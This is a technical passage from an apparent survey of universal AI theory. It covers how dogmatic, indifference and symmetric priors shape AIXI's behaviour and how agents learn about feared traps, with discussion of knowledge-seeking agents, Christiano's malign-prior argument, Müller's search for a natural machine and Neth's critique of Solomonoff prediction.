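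$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h\beta) \;\ge\; \frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\, V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent departs only if departure has at least 101 times the value of obedience under the old mixture. If the best departure has value 0.5, obedience's value must be below about 0.005. Even then, the agent may obey a little longer if it does better by planning to depart at a later step.

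A supervisor might try to make the agent abandon $\pi$ by withholding all reward while the agent follows it. This can work because the agent's estimate of how much reward $\pi$ earns then falls towards zero. But if $\varepsilon$ is small, the supervisor must withhold reward almost without exception. If a fault delivers a reward of 1 once every 1,000 steps on average, the policy keeps a value of about 0.001. An agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ might then abandon $\pi$, but one with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ would keep following it.

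If $\pi$ earns a steady reward in the true environment, the prior can keep the agent following $\pi$ forever. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ is deterministic and following $\pi$ always has a true value of at least $c$. As in Orseau's proof, the weight of $\mu$ within $\xi$ never falls below its starting weight $w(\mu)$, so $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ never falls below $c\,w(\mu)$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than this, the agent never departs from $\pi$. For example, if the safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the true environment has a starting weight of one in a million, $\varepsilon = 4 \times 10^{-7}$ is small enough. In a random environment, an unlucky run of percepts could push the weight of $\mu$ below $w(\mu)$, but the probability that it ever drops below $\delta\,w(\mu)$ is at most $\delta$. A small enough $\varepsilon$ therefore makes departure as unlikely as one wishes.

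If the agent departs even once, by accident, the dogma stops affecting what it does. Any percept other than observation 0 with reward 0 refutes $\nu$ and leaves the agent with the old mixture. If the agent does receive observation 0 with reward 0, its belief in $\nu$ grows, but $\nu$ now predicts reward 0 whatever the agent does, so it adds zero to the value of every action and cannot change their order. In either case the agent acts from then on as an AIXI with the old mixture would. In the two-lever example, a mechanical fault that pulled the untried lever would end the fear in one step if the trap were spurious, but would put the agent in hell if the trap were real.

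Leike and Hutter mention another way an agent can overcome the dogmatic prior, though only in sequence prediction. Hutter showed in 2005 that an agent with a constant horizon of one step learns to predict correctly. Leike and Hutter say that no threat of hell can deter such an agent, because it cares only about its next reward.

In the bit example, when the next bit is 1 and the policy announces 0, obeying earns nothing at the next step, the same as in hell. An agent with a long horizon still values obedience at about 1/3, because it counts the rewards from later correct announcements. For the one-step agent, the value of obeying at such a step shrinks towards zero as it learns the sequence. The value of announcing 1 stays at least $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,w(\mu)$, because the true environment's weight within $\xi$ never falls below its starting value. Eventually the agent announces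 1, receives a reward of 1 and refutes $\nu$.

A short horizon would not lead the agent in the two-lever example to try the other lever. At the next step, the safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the feared hell gives 0. A one-step agent that is 99% sure of the trap therefore stays with the safe lever, just as a far-sighted one does. It would ignore the threat only if hell began later, after the untried lever had given its first reward of 0.9.

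### Imitating any computable policy

Theorem 7 applies only after histories in which the policy still has enough expected value. Leike and Hutter remove this condition in Corollary 8 but allow a small error. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ for which AIXI's value at the start differs from that of $\pi$ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every environment, including incomputable ones.

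The proof uses discounting to choose $k$ large enough to cover the effective horizon, so that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total weight falls on later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $k$ must be at least 459. Two policies that choose the same actions for the first $k$ steps earn the same expected rewards over those steps, so their values at the start differ by less than $\varepsilon$.

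It remains to make AIXI follow $\pi$ for $k$ steps. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many histories of at most that length. The old mixture gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them, because it always leaves some chance of future rewards, so the smallest of these values is also positive. Theorem 7, applied with a threshold $\varepsilon'$ below that smallest value, makes AIXI follow $\pi$ throughout the first $k$ steps.

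The required threshold can be very small. If the class contains $\xi$ itself, as it does under the standard prior, it also contains an environment that copies $\xi$ up to some step and gives reward 1 from then on. This environment makes the same predictions as $\xi$ up to that step, so it keeps its starting weight, and the value of $\pi$ cannot be lower than that weight. If the environment for each of the first 459 steps takes 40 bits to specify, the value of $\pi$ never falls below $2^{-40}$, or about $10^{-12}$, during those steps. A dogmatic prior with a slightly lower threshold, which leaves roughly one part in a trillion of doubt about the dogma, would keep the agent following $\pi$ for all those steps, whatever it experienced.

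The imitation is exact for an agent with a finite lifetime, which gives no weight to rewards after some step $m$. By Corollary 9, for any policy, some universal mixture makes that policy's action the only optimal one at every step up to $m$. The policy need not be computable, because a finite table can list its action for every history up to that length.

Leike and Hutter also show that a universal prior can undermine a finite-lifetime agent without making it fear traps. Their *indifference prior* comes from a universal Turing machine that reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to decide which of the agent's first $m$ actions to reverse. All strings of $m$ bits carry equal weight, so the agent's choices have no effect on the probabilities of what it will see. Every policy is then optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Under a dogmatic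 prior, by contrast, the agent has a strict preference at every step.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

These results also affect a proposed measure of intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, the score of a policy is its value at the start in a universal mixture:

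$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu} .$$

Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because heaven and hell both have positive weight and no policy can change the reward it gets there. AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same mixture as the measure. An agent that minimises expected reward in that mixture has the lowest score.

Corollary 13 shows that for any measure $\Upsilon_{\xi}$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$, different from the measure's own $\xi$, whose AIXI scores within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The reward-minimiser is incomputable, but a computable policy can store the minimiser's actions for the first $k$ steps in a table and score almost as badly. A prior dogmatic about that policy then makes AIXI follow it. This AIXI maximises expected reward by its own beliefs, which give positive weight to every environment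 that the measure includes, yet it behaves almost exactly like an agent trying to earn as little as possible.

Another approach, used in Corollary 14, is to keep the agent fixed and change the measure. The construction uses an environment in which a given AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. The new measure gives this environment weight $1-\varepsilon$ and the old mixture weight $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. The agent's prior is not dogmatic here, and the agent behaves exactly as before because only the weights used to score it have changed.

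Finally, by Corollary 15, every computable policy has an intelligence score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum under some universal mixture. For example, under a prior dogmatic about doing nothing, AIXI has the top score by definition and does almost nothing, so the policy of doing nothing scores almost as well.

Leike and Hutter conclude from these results that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. The proofs establish that universality alone places almost no restriction on how AIXI acts. Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind their bad priors unnatural, and the proofs leave open whether a prior chosen for other reasons would have the same effect.

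## What can be learned about a trap without entering it

Experience never refutes the environment at the centre of a dogmatic prior, because that environment copies the mixture's predictions exactly. Most trap hypotheses are not exact copies, and they also make predictions about parts of the world the agent considers safe, which can turn out to be wrong. An agent might therefore lose a mistaken fear by exploring only where it expects no harm.

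### Three kinds of evidence

An agent that fears an untried lever can gather evidence from safe observations, from tests that it can undo, and from pulling the lever.

An agent can learn about a trap without entering it when the hypothesis that predicts the trap also predicts something the agent can observe safely. Suppose the agent suspects that a wiring fault has turned the second lever into a trap, and that the same fault would make a lamp on the panel flicker. A steady lamp is then evidence against the fault, and so against the trap. Leike's statement that an agent receives no evidence about what would have happened on actions it did not take therefore holds only for direct evidence. Similarly, Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that keeps surviving stops believing that its current course of action is deadly.

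An agent can test a feared action by trying a weaker version that can be undone. It might push the lever halfway and let it spring back, or drop a stone off a cliff before it considers jumping.

Pulling the lever gives direct but incomplete evidence. Any reward above 0 refutes the hypothesis that a pull leads to hell at once. A reward of 0 does not prove that hypothesis, because the zeros might stop after a thousand steps. A good first reward also does not rule out that hell begins a thousand steps after the pull, which the agent can check only by waiting. Aslanides remarks that the most general classes always contain hypotheses the agent cannot falsify, such as that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday.

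Aslanides also built a case in which only the feared actions could help. His agent starts in the corner of a grid maze, with a prior that gives the neighbouring squares a high probability, though less than 1, of being traps. In a trap it would lose 5 units of reward per step forever, compared with 1 per step for waiting. The maze contains no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole simulation and never earns a positive reward.

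### The limit on safe evidence

Safe observations can do only so much, and the limit follows from the definitions alone. Let $\mu$ be the true environment. Let $\nu$ be an environment that gives the same probability as $\mu$ to every history in which the agent never takes the feared action, and let $h$ be any such history. Dividing Bayes' rule for $\nu$ by Bayes' rule for $\mu$ cancels the mixture and leaves

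$$\frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\mu \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu)}{w(\mu)} \cdot \frac{\nu(h)}{\mu(h)} = \frac{w(\nu)}{w(\mu)} .$$

The policy does not appear in this equation, so it doesn't matter how many safe actions the agent took or whether it chose them for reward, for information or at random. If two environments differ only after the feared action, no policy that avoids that action can change their relative odds. The odds can change only if the history contains the action, taken either by the agent or by a mentor in its place.

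Every computable environment has a matched trap hypothesis, so the equation applies to at least one $\nu$ that contains a real trap. Safe evidence may eliminate every other trap hypothesis, but the odds of a trap against the true environment $\mu$ stay at or above the prior odds $r = w(\nu)/w(\mu)$. If $\mu$ is the only trap-free hypothesis that remains, the agent's belief in a trap is at least $r/(1+r)$.

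### How small the odds can be

The standard prior, $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, gives a lower bound on $r$, because a program for the matched trap hypothesis needs only the program for $\mu$, a description of the trigger and a fixed routine that responds to it with zeros. If the trigger takes $\ell$ bits and the routine $c$ bits, then

$$K(\nu) \le K(\mu) + \ell + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \ge 2^{-(\ell + c)} .$$

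A trigger such as "the first use of the second lever" has a short description. A trigger at a particular step must include the step's number, which takes about 20 bits for a step near one million, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. If $\ell + c$ is 5 bits, $r$ is at least 1/32, so the belief in a trap cannot fall below about 3% when only the truth and its trapped copy remain.

A 3% belief in the trap would not stop the agent in the two-lever example, which pulls the lever at any belief below 4/9. The bound shows that some fear always remains, but not that it is enough to stop the agent from pulling. Because it is only a lower bound, the fear may be stronger. The program for $\mu$ has to describe what the untried lever really does, while the program for the trapped environment does not. If that description takes 100 bits, replacing it with "reward 0 forever" may make the trap program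 shorter than the true one, which would put $r$ above 1. Hypotheses that place heaven behind the lever are about as short as those that place hell there, and safe evidence cannot rule them out either.

The constant $c$ depends on the universal Turing machine. A bad machine only delays a predictor in reaching the right answer, but for an agent that avoids the lever, it sets odds that no later safe observation will change.

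Another bound holds whatever the true environment is. Under the standard prior, the class includes an environment that behaves like the whole mixture $\xi$ until the agent takes the feared action and then gives reward 0 forever. Like the dogmatic environment, it keeps at least its starting weight through every safe history, so the agent's belief in a trap can never fall below that weight while the agent avoids the action.

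A trap may even be triggered by any departure from a whole policy $\pi$. The environment with this trap, the dogmatic environment for $\pi$, is therefore already in the standard prior with a weight of at least about $2^{-(K(\pi)+c)}$, and a dogmatic prior only makes that weight large. To make it large, Leike and Hutter need roughly $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ bits, which describe the original machine $U$, the policy and the threshold $\varepsilon$.

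### A lamp beside the levers

An extension of the two-lever example shows both what safe evidence achieves and where it stops. Suppose that a lamp lights up after every pull of the safe lever. In the true environment the lamp is always green, and the untried lever pays 0.9. The agent also believes in two environments where the untried lever leads to hell:

- Under the *bad-wiring theory*, the lamp is green or red with equal probability at each step.
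- Under the matched trap hypothesis, the lamp is always green.

The prior odds are 1 for the truth, 10 for the bad-wiring theory and 0.1 for the matched trap hypothesis. The bad-wiring theory predicts each green lamp only half as well as the truth does, so each one halves its odds. After $n$ green lamps, the belief in a trap is

$$p_n = \frac{10 \cdot 2^{-n} + 0.1}{1 + 10 \cdot 2^{-n} + 0.1} .$$

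| Green lamps seen | Belief in a trap, matched odds 0.1 | Belief in a trap, matched odds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 92% |
| 2 | 72% | 82% |
| 4 | 42% | 72% |
| 6 | 20% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 67% |
| No limit | 9% | 67% |

With matched odds of 0.1, the agent's belief in the trap falls below 4/9 at the fourth lamp, but the agent does not pull yet. The 4/9 threshold applies when the agent learns nothing by waiting. Here, one more safe step gives up little reward and might produce a red lamp, which would prove that the trap is real.

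Take a discount factor of 0.99 and write $x = 10 \cdot 2^{-n}$ for the remaining odds of the bad-wiring theory. Pulling now has value $0.9/(1.1+x)$. Waiting for one more lamp, and pulling only if it is green, has value

$$0.01 \cdot 0.5 + 0.99 \cdot \frac{0.9 + 0.25x}{1.1 + x} .$$

The term $0.25x$ covers the case of bad wiring, in which the lamp is red half the time and the agent then keeps its 0.5. After nine green lamps, waiting has value 0.8052 and pulling 0.8039, so the agent waits. After ten, waiting has value 0.8101 and pulling 0.8110, so it pulls. Its belief in a trap is about 10% at that point, and it receives 0.9 per step from then on.

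AIXI makes this comparison as part of its ordinary planning. In Aslanides's software, the planner does this by updating the agent's beliefs at each simulated step and restoring them afterwards.

The ten steps of caution protect the agent against only one of the two traps. If the wiring is bad, the chance that the agent sees no red lamp before it pulls is 1 in 1,024. If the matched trap hypothesis is true, the agent sees ten green lamps, pulls, and ends up in hell. Under its prior, this plan has about a 1% chance of ending in hell, nearly all of it from the matched trap.

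If the matched trap hypothesis instead starts at odds of 2, the green lamps eliminate the bad-wiring theory just as quickly, but the belief in a trap never falls below two thirds, and a pull is never worth more than 0.3. The agent therefore never pulls, even once it is convinced that the wiring is sound. It eventually pulls if the matched odds start below 0.8, which corresponds to a belief of 4/9, but above that no number of green lamps is enough.

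### Tests that can be undone

Suppose the agent can push the untried lever halfway and let it spring back. The push takes one step and earns no reward. It makes a grinding noise with probability 0.9 if there is a trap behind the lever and 0.1 if there isn't.

An agent with a belief of 0.6 in the trap would not pull outright, because a pull has value 0.36. Silence, which it expects with probability 0.42, would lower its belief to 1/7 and raise the value of a pull to 0.771. A noise would raise its belief to 93%, and it would stay with the safe lever. Testing first therefore has value

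$$0.99 \cdot (0.42 \cdot 0.771 + 0.58 \cdot 0.5) \approx 0.608,$$

which is more than the 0.5 from never testing. An agent that would otherwise have avoided the lever forever now has a way to recover.

In the formal theory, though, a half-push is an action like any other, so the limit on safe evidence applies to it. Under one matched trap hypothesis, a half-push behaves exactly as it does in the true environment, but a full pull leads to hell, so no number of half-pushes changes the odds of that hypothesis against the truth. The test works only against hypotheses that connect the noise with the trap.

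The agent may also fear the test. If it gives probability $q$ to an environment in which even a half-push leads to hell, the value of testing falls to $0.608(1-q)$, which is below 0.5 once $q$ exceeds about 0.18. It takes less fear to prevent the test than to prevent a pull, because the agent has less to gain from the test.

In some settings, an agent can undo every test. A Markov chain is *ergodic* if the process is certain to return to any state that it leaves, and can leave every state. Aslanides informally describes this as having no traps, because the agent can move around freely without making a mistake it cannot recover from. But general reinforcement learning does not assume ergodicity, and for any action, some computable environment makes its effects permanent. The agent can therefore also be wrong about whether a test can be undone.

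### Measuring information

AIXI counts information only for the reward it may bring. Other agents seek information for its own sake, which requires a way to measure it. *Information gain* is the distance that a percept moves the agent's beliefs. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines it as the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, between the beliefs after the evidence and those before it:

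$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid e)\, \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid e)}{w(\nu)} .$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Evidence that settles an even choice between two hypotheses gives 1 bit.

Aslanides instead starts from the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, where entropy measures uncertainty. For a single percept the two measures can disagree. If a surprise moves an agent from 99% confidence to 50%, its entropy rises by about 0.92 bits, which counts as a loss, while the KL divergence records a gain of about 2.3 bits. Averaged over the percepts that the agent expects, the two measures agree. Substituting Bayes' rule gives their common value, the *expected information gain*:

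$$\sum_{e} \xi(e)\, \mathrm{IG}(e) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) \sum_{e} \nu(e)\, \log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

The right-hand side measures how far each hypothesis's forecast of the next percept differs from the mixture's, weighted by the agent's belief in that hypothesis. If all hypotheses agree about what follows an action, the agent can learn nothing by taking it. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) traces the idea of choosing actions by this quantity to Lindley in 1956.

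### Agents that seek knowledge

A *knowledge-seeking agent* maximises information rather than maximising reward as AIXI does. Orseau introduced the idea in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as a model halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. The agent needs no teacher to supply rewards because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

The 2011 design worked with deterministic environments, in which an agent can look for information by looking for surprise. One version, the Shannon agent, scores each percept by $-\log_2 \xi(e)$, so a percept is worth more the less probable it was. The average score is then the entropy of the agent's forecast. That entropy has two parts:

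$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = \underbrace{\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)}_{\text{information}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{noise}} .$$

In a deterministic environment each hypothesis is certain about the next percept, so the noise term is zero and seeking entropy is the same as seeking information. In a random environment the noise term can make up most of the entropy. For example, a badly tuned television might show one of about a million equally likely pictures at each step. If every hypothesis agrees about this, watching it gives about 20 bits of entropy per step and no information. Pulling the second lever in the two-lever example gives at most 1 bit of entropy, so the Shannon agent would rather watch the television forever.

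Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter removed this flaw in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) with an agent called KL-KSA, which maximises expected information gain. The television is worth nothing to this agent because the pictures don't change its beliefs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) warns that if the agent's forecasts add up to less than 1 and it does not first rescale them, it may fail to seek knowledge even when a single action would tell two environments apart.

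Aslanides compared KL-KSA with two entropy-seeking agents, the Shannon agent and a variant called Square, which scores a percept by $-\xi(e)$. With a source of random percepts beside the starting position, both entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and stayed to observe it, while KL-KSA explored normally.

He then placed all three in a 10-by-10 maze with one dispenser, which gave a reward 75% of the time. With a model that treats each square as a separate unknown, KL-KSA visited 98.8% of the reachable squares in 200 steps, Square 86.9% and Shannon 72.7%, averaged over 50 runs. With a model in which the only unknown was the dispenser's location, KL-KSA visited 77.2%, because it had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser and wandered at random from then on. These tests measure how widely an agent explores, and the maze contained no traps.

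Expected information gain is hard to compute outside small mazes. Aslanides found that the planning time of KL-KSA grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, concludes that information gain is powerful in theory but still hard to estimate efficiently and to use in difficult tasks. It describes one approximation that trains several models of the environment and measures how much their predictions differ. This method would estimate no information gain from pulling an untried lever if all the models happened to predict the same result.

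### What a feared action is worth to a knowledge seeker

In the two-lever example, the safe lever offers no information, because both hypotheses predict 0.5. A pull of the untried lever settles the question between them, so its expected information gain is the entropy of the agent's belief $p$:

| Belief in the trap | Expected reward from pulling (safe lever: 0.5) | Expected information from pulling (safe lever: 0) |
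|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.469 bits |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.971 bits |
| 99% | 0.009 | 0.081 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.0009 | 0.011 bits |

A knowledge seeker with nothing else to learn pulls the lever at every belief short of complete certainty. It has no 4/9 threshold because it ignores the reward it might lose. Even with a prior that is 99.9% dogmatic, it pulls the lever because it expects to gain 0.011 bits of information.

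Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Given the limit on safe evidence, it cannot learn to predict what a feared lever does without pulling it. If the lever remains available, the agent must therefore pull it at some point.

They also report that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which seems to contradict this. The two results are consistent if a trap, for this agent, is a place where it can learn nothing more. Heaven and hell are both such places if every percept there is the same, and the agent then has no reason to prefer one to the other. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau makes the related point that an agent that can manipulate its own inputs can fake its rewards but cannot fake knowledge in this way.

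A trap can therefore make a knowledge seeker postpone a dangerous experiment. Suppose the agent lives for 50 steps and has a book that answers ten yes-or-no questions. Each answer takes one step to read and is worth 1 bit. The agent believes with probability 0.6 that pulling the lever leads to hell, where it could not read. If it pulls the lever first, it expects 0.97 bits from the pull and a 40% chance of the book's 10 bits, or 4.97 bits in all. If it reads the book first, it expects 10.97 bits. So it reads all ten answers and then pulls the lever, still with a 60% belief in hell because none of the answers concerned the trap.

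An agent that pursued both reward and information could limit such experiments, for example by alternating between the two goals. KL-KSA has no such limit. If the trap is real, KL-KSA gives up 0.5 units of reward per step for the rest of its life to gain less than one bit of information.

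## Whether a better universal prior prevents the problem

One objection is that nobody would choose the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter designed a machine to produce it, whereas an ordinary programming language has no instruction that sends an agent to hell for disobeying a policy. Orseau's theorem shows that no universal prior works in every environment, but a sensible one might still prevent most mistaken fears of traps.

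### What an ordinary language charges for a dogma

Program length gives the reply some support. Under the standard prior, the dogmatic environment for a policy $\pi$ has a weight of about $2^{-(K(\pi)+c)}$, where $c$ is the length of the fixed routine that delivers hell. If $c$ is 10 and $\pi$ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the weight is about $10^{-304}$, which is too small to affect any realistic decision. An ordinary language therefore won't make AIXI follow an arbitrary, complicated policy.

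Simple policies get much less protection. "Do nothing" or "always use the safe lever" might take 5 bits, which gives the dogmatic environment a weight of $2^{-15}$, or about 1 in 33,000. That is still too little to deter the agent in the two-lever example, but the margin of safety is only 15 bits, roughly two characters of program text. Translators between real programming languages are far longer than that, so a language could make this dogma likely through an accident of design.

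An ordinary language can also give high odds to a matched trap hypothesis, because hell may be shorter to describe than the untried lever's real effect.

### Punishment by simulators

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested another way for an ordinary universal prior to contain threats. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in them. Those beings might simulate other universes to influence anyone there who reasons with a universal prior. An agent that took this possibility seriously might avoid actions it expected the simulators to punish.

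Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, compares the lengths of the two explanations. The direct explanation of the agent's observations consists of the laws of its universe and a pointer to the agent's place in it. The rival explanation consists of the laws of the simulators' universe and a pointer to one simulation. The second pointer may be shorter, because the simulators would mostly simulate decision-makers, while the direct explanation must distinguish the agent from all the stars and dust clouds. Wyeth finds it unclear which explanation is shorter overall.

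He had earlier rejected the argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. Neither side has a proof, but he still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the simulators' universe would have to meet many conditions. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes.

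Wyeth expects the fear to fade, though perhaps only after many years, as important moments pass without any intervention. Those uneventful years are evidence against simulators who would intervene whatever the agent did, but not against simulators who punish only an action that the agent avoids.

### How many bits separate a good machine from a bad one

A more exact way to call a machine unnatural is to measure how hard it is to translate between it and an accepted one. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the length of the compilers, the extra code that one machine needs in order to run another's programs. Here $U$ is the original machine, and $m$ is the agent's lifetime in steps:

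| Bad prior | Bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $K(U) + K(m) + O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon) + O(1)$ | $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ |

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last entry is 7 bits, since $-\log_2 0.01$ is about 6.64. One machine with this property reads seven bits before each program. If all seven are 0, it runs the program as $U$ would. Otherwise it runs the program the same way until the agent first departs from $\pi$, then returns observation 0 and reward 0 forever.

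This machine runs any program for $U$ normally if the program has seven zeros in front. With any of the other 127 seven-bit prefixes, the program is policed, so the agent gives the dogma 127/128 of its belief. Departing from $\pi$ is then worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008, which is below $\varepsilon$. (The weights in Leike and Hutter's proof are slightly different and would take eight bits.) A much stronger dogma needs only a few more bits, and 20 are enough for an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million.

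In the other direction, $U$ needs a description of itself, the policy and the threshold. The policy's description can be very long, but it is short for "do nothing".

Accepting only machines with short compilers in both directions would exclude the indifference machine for a long-lived agent, because the table needs 1,000 bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps. It would also exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but not dogmas about simple ones, even if the compiler for running $U$ on the new machine were limited to one bit. In the two-lever example, an agent whose old belief in the trap is 0.1 values a pull at 0.81. A one-bit prefix that makes half of all programs punish a pull cuts this to 0.405, and the agent stays with the safe lever.

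The test also needs a reference machine but doesn't specify which one to use. Using the dogmatic machine as the reference swaps the two compiler lengths without changing either. If both are short, each machine passes when the other is the reference. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that the requirement only moves the choice to the reference machine.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine. He begins with a simple universal machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, and a string of a million random bits. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints that string when its input is 0. If the first bit of the input is 1, it runs the rest as $U_{\text{nice}}$ would. Both machines are universal, yet the string has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on $U_{\text{nice}}$ and more than 1/2 on $U_{\text{bad}}$.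 $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs one extra bit to emulate $U_{\text{nice}}$, while $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million to emulate $U_{\text{bad}}$.

Müller turned this difference into a random walk between universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, chosen only from those that would make it behave like a universal machine from then on. The walk then moves to that machine. Machines that are hard to emulate should receive few visits. If the long-run shares of visits settled into a stationary distribution, they would measure how natural each machine is.

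Müller proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses an endless chain $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all 0, the walk leaves the chain for an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it goes on to $M_{i+1}$. The chance of leaving at stage $i$ is $2^{-i}$, so the chance of never leaving is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.289 .$$

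A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has at least a 29% chance of moving through new machines forever, without coming back.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to a fixed universal machine when a certain string appears in its input, but someone has to choose the string and the machine. Even then, the distribution might not rule out a simple dogma. Müller bounds the ratio of two machines' probabilities using the number of bits each needs to emulate the other. If the dogmatic machine needs 7 bits to emulate $U$, and $U$ needs 50 bits to emulate the dogmatic machine, the bound allows the dogmatic machine's probability to be anywhere from $2^{-50}$ to 128 times that of $U$.

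Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. The strings that a machine prints are names for things, and any computable renaming turns one acceptable set of machines into another. For example, one person may describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first, and another by listing their velocities first. Neither order is more natural, but the two can give the same state different complexities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His argument is informal when applied to methods other than his own, but it is strong, because anyone proposing a new method would have to justify preferring one naming scheme to another.

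### Equal weight for heaven and hell

One renaming that matters especially to an agent replaces every reward $r$ with $1-r$, which turns hell into heaven. A prior is symmetric in this sense if it gives each environment the same weight as its reward-reversed copy. Shane Legg and Joel Veness used symmetric priors in 2013, and Leike and Hutter mention them as a natural way to give random behaviour an intelligence score of 1/2.

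Symmetry would weaken a dogma considerably. Take a policy that ignores rewards, such as "always use the safe lever", and an old mixture that is already symmetric. For every environment that punishes departure with hell, the prior must now include an equally probable one that rewards it with heaven. If the two together hold 99% of the agent's belief, departing is worth at most

$$0.99 \cdot 0.5 + 0.01 \cdot 1 = 0.505 .$$

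The agent therefore follows the policy only while it expects more than about half the maximum reward from it. Under the ordinary dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent could keep following a policy with an expected reward of just over 0.01.

Even with a symmetric prior, an agent can fail to recover from a mistaken fear of a trap. If the safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 and the untried one would give 0.9, the agent stays with the safe lever because it treats pulling the other as close to a coin toss between heaven and hell. Symmetry removes the bias towards hell, but the agent still avoids the gamble when its safe reward is high enough.

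### Why convergence protects predictions and not actions

In pure prediction, the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that when any two Solomonoff priors receive the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event almost surely goes to zero. This happens because each prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. If a translator between the two machines takes $c$ bits, this fraction is about $2^{-c}$.

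The same inequality limits how much a poor choice of machine can worsen predictions in total. If we score each forecast by $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened, one machine's total over the whole sequence can be at most about $c$ bits worse than the other's. A 20-bit disadvantage spread over a million forecasts averages 0.00002 bits per forecast.

For an agent, the inequality still holds for every sequence of actions and percepts, but it limits only the total error in forecasts of what follows the actions the agent takes. A forecast about an untried action doesn't count toward that total, so the whole 20-bit disadvantage can remain in that one forecast and change the odds of a trap by a factor of a million.

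Consider two agents that have ruled out everything except the true environment and its matched trap hypothesis. Their machines differ by a little over 4 bits on the odds of the trap:

| Odds of trap to truth | Forecast for the safe lever | Value of a pull | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5, with certainty | 0.82 | Pull |
| 2 | 0.5, with certainty | 0.30 | Stay |

Given the same history of safe pulls, the agents agree on everything they will see if they keep using the safe lever. They still disagree by 0.52 about the value of the other lever, and another million safe pulls would not change that.

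Neth raises a further difficulty that applies even to prediction. Solomonoff priors are incomputable, so a real system would have to use a computable approximation, and two approximations may never converge. The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which takes any computable prior and builds a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the prior gives probability at most 1/2. The prior therefore gives the whole sequence probability zero. Yet a program can generate this sequence, because the prior is computable.

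Every computable prior therefore excludes some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that priors which differ in this way can give a positive probability to shared evidence pushing them towards maximal disagreement. So defenders of Solomonoff prediction can appeal to convergence or to computable approximations, but not both.

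Neth's argument is about prediction, but it leaves a computable agent worse off than AIXI. Two AIXIs with different universal Turing machines come to agree at least about the consequences of the course of action they both follow, while two computable approximations might not.

### Leaving the risks to the prior

Neth adds that lasting disagreement need not be a problem for subjective Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses an agent's substantive beliefs about the world. Leonard Savage, a statistician and leading defender of this view, accepted that honest people who communicate freely might still disagree.

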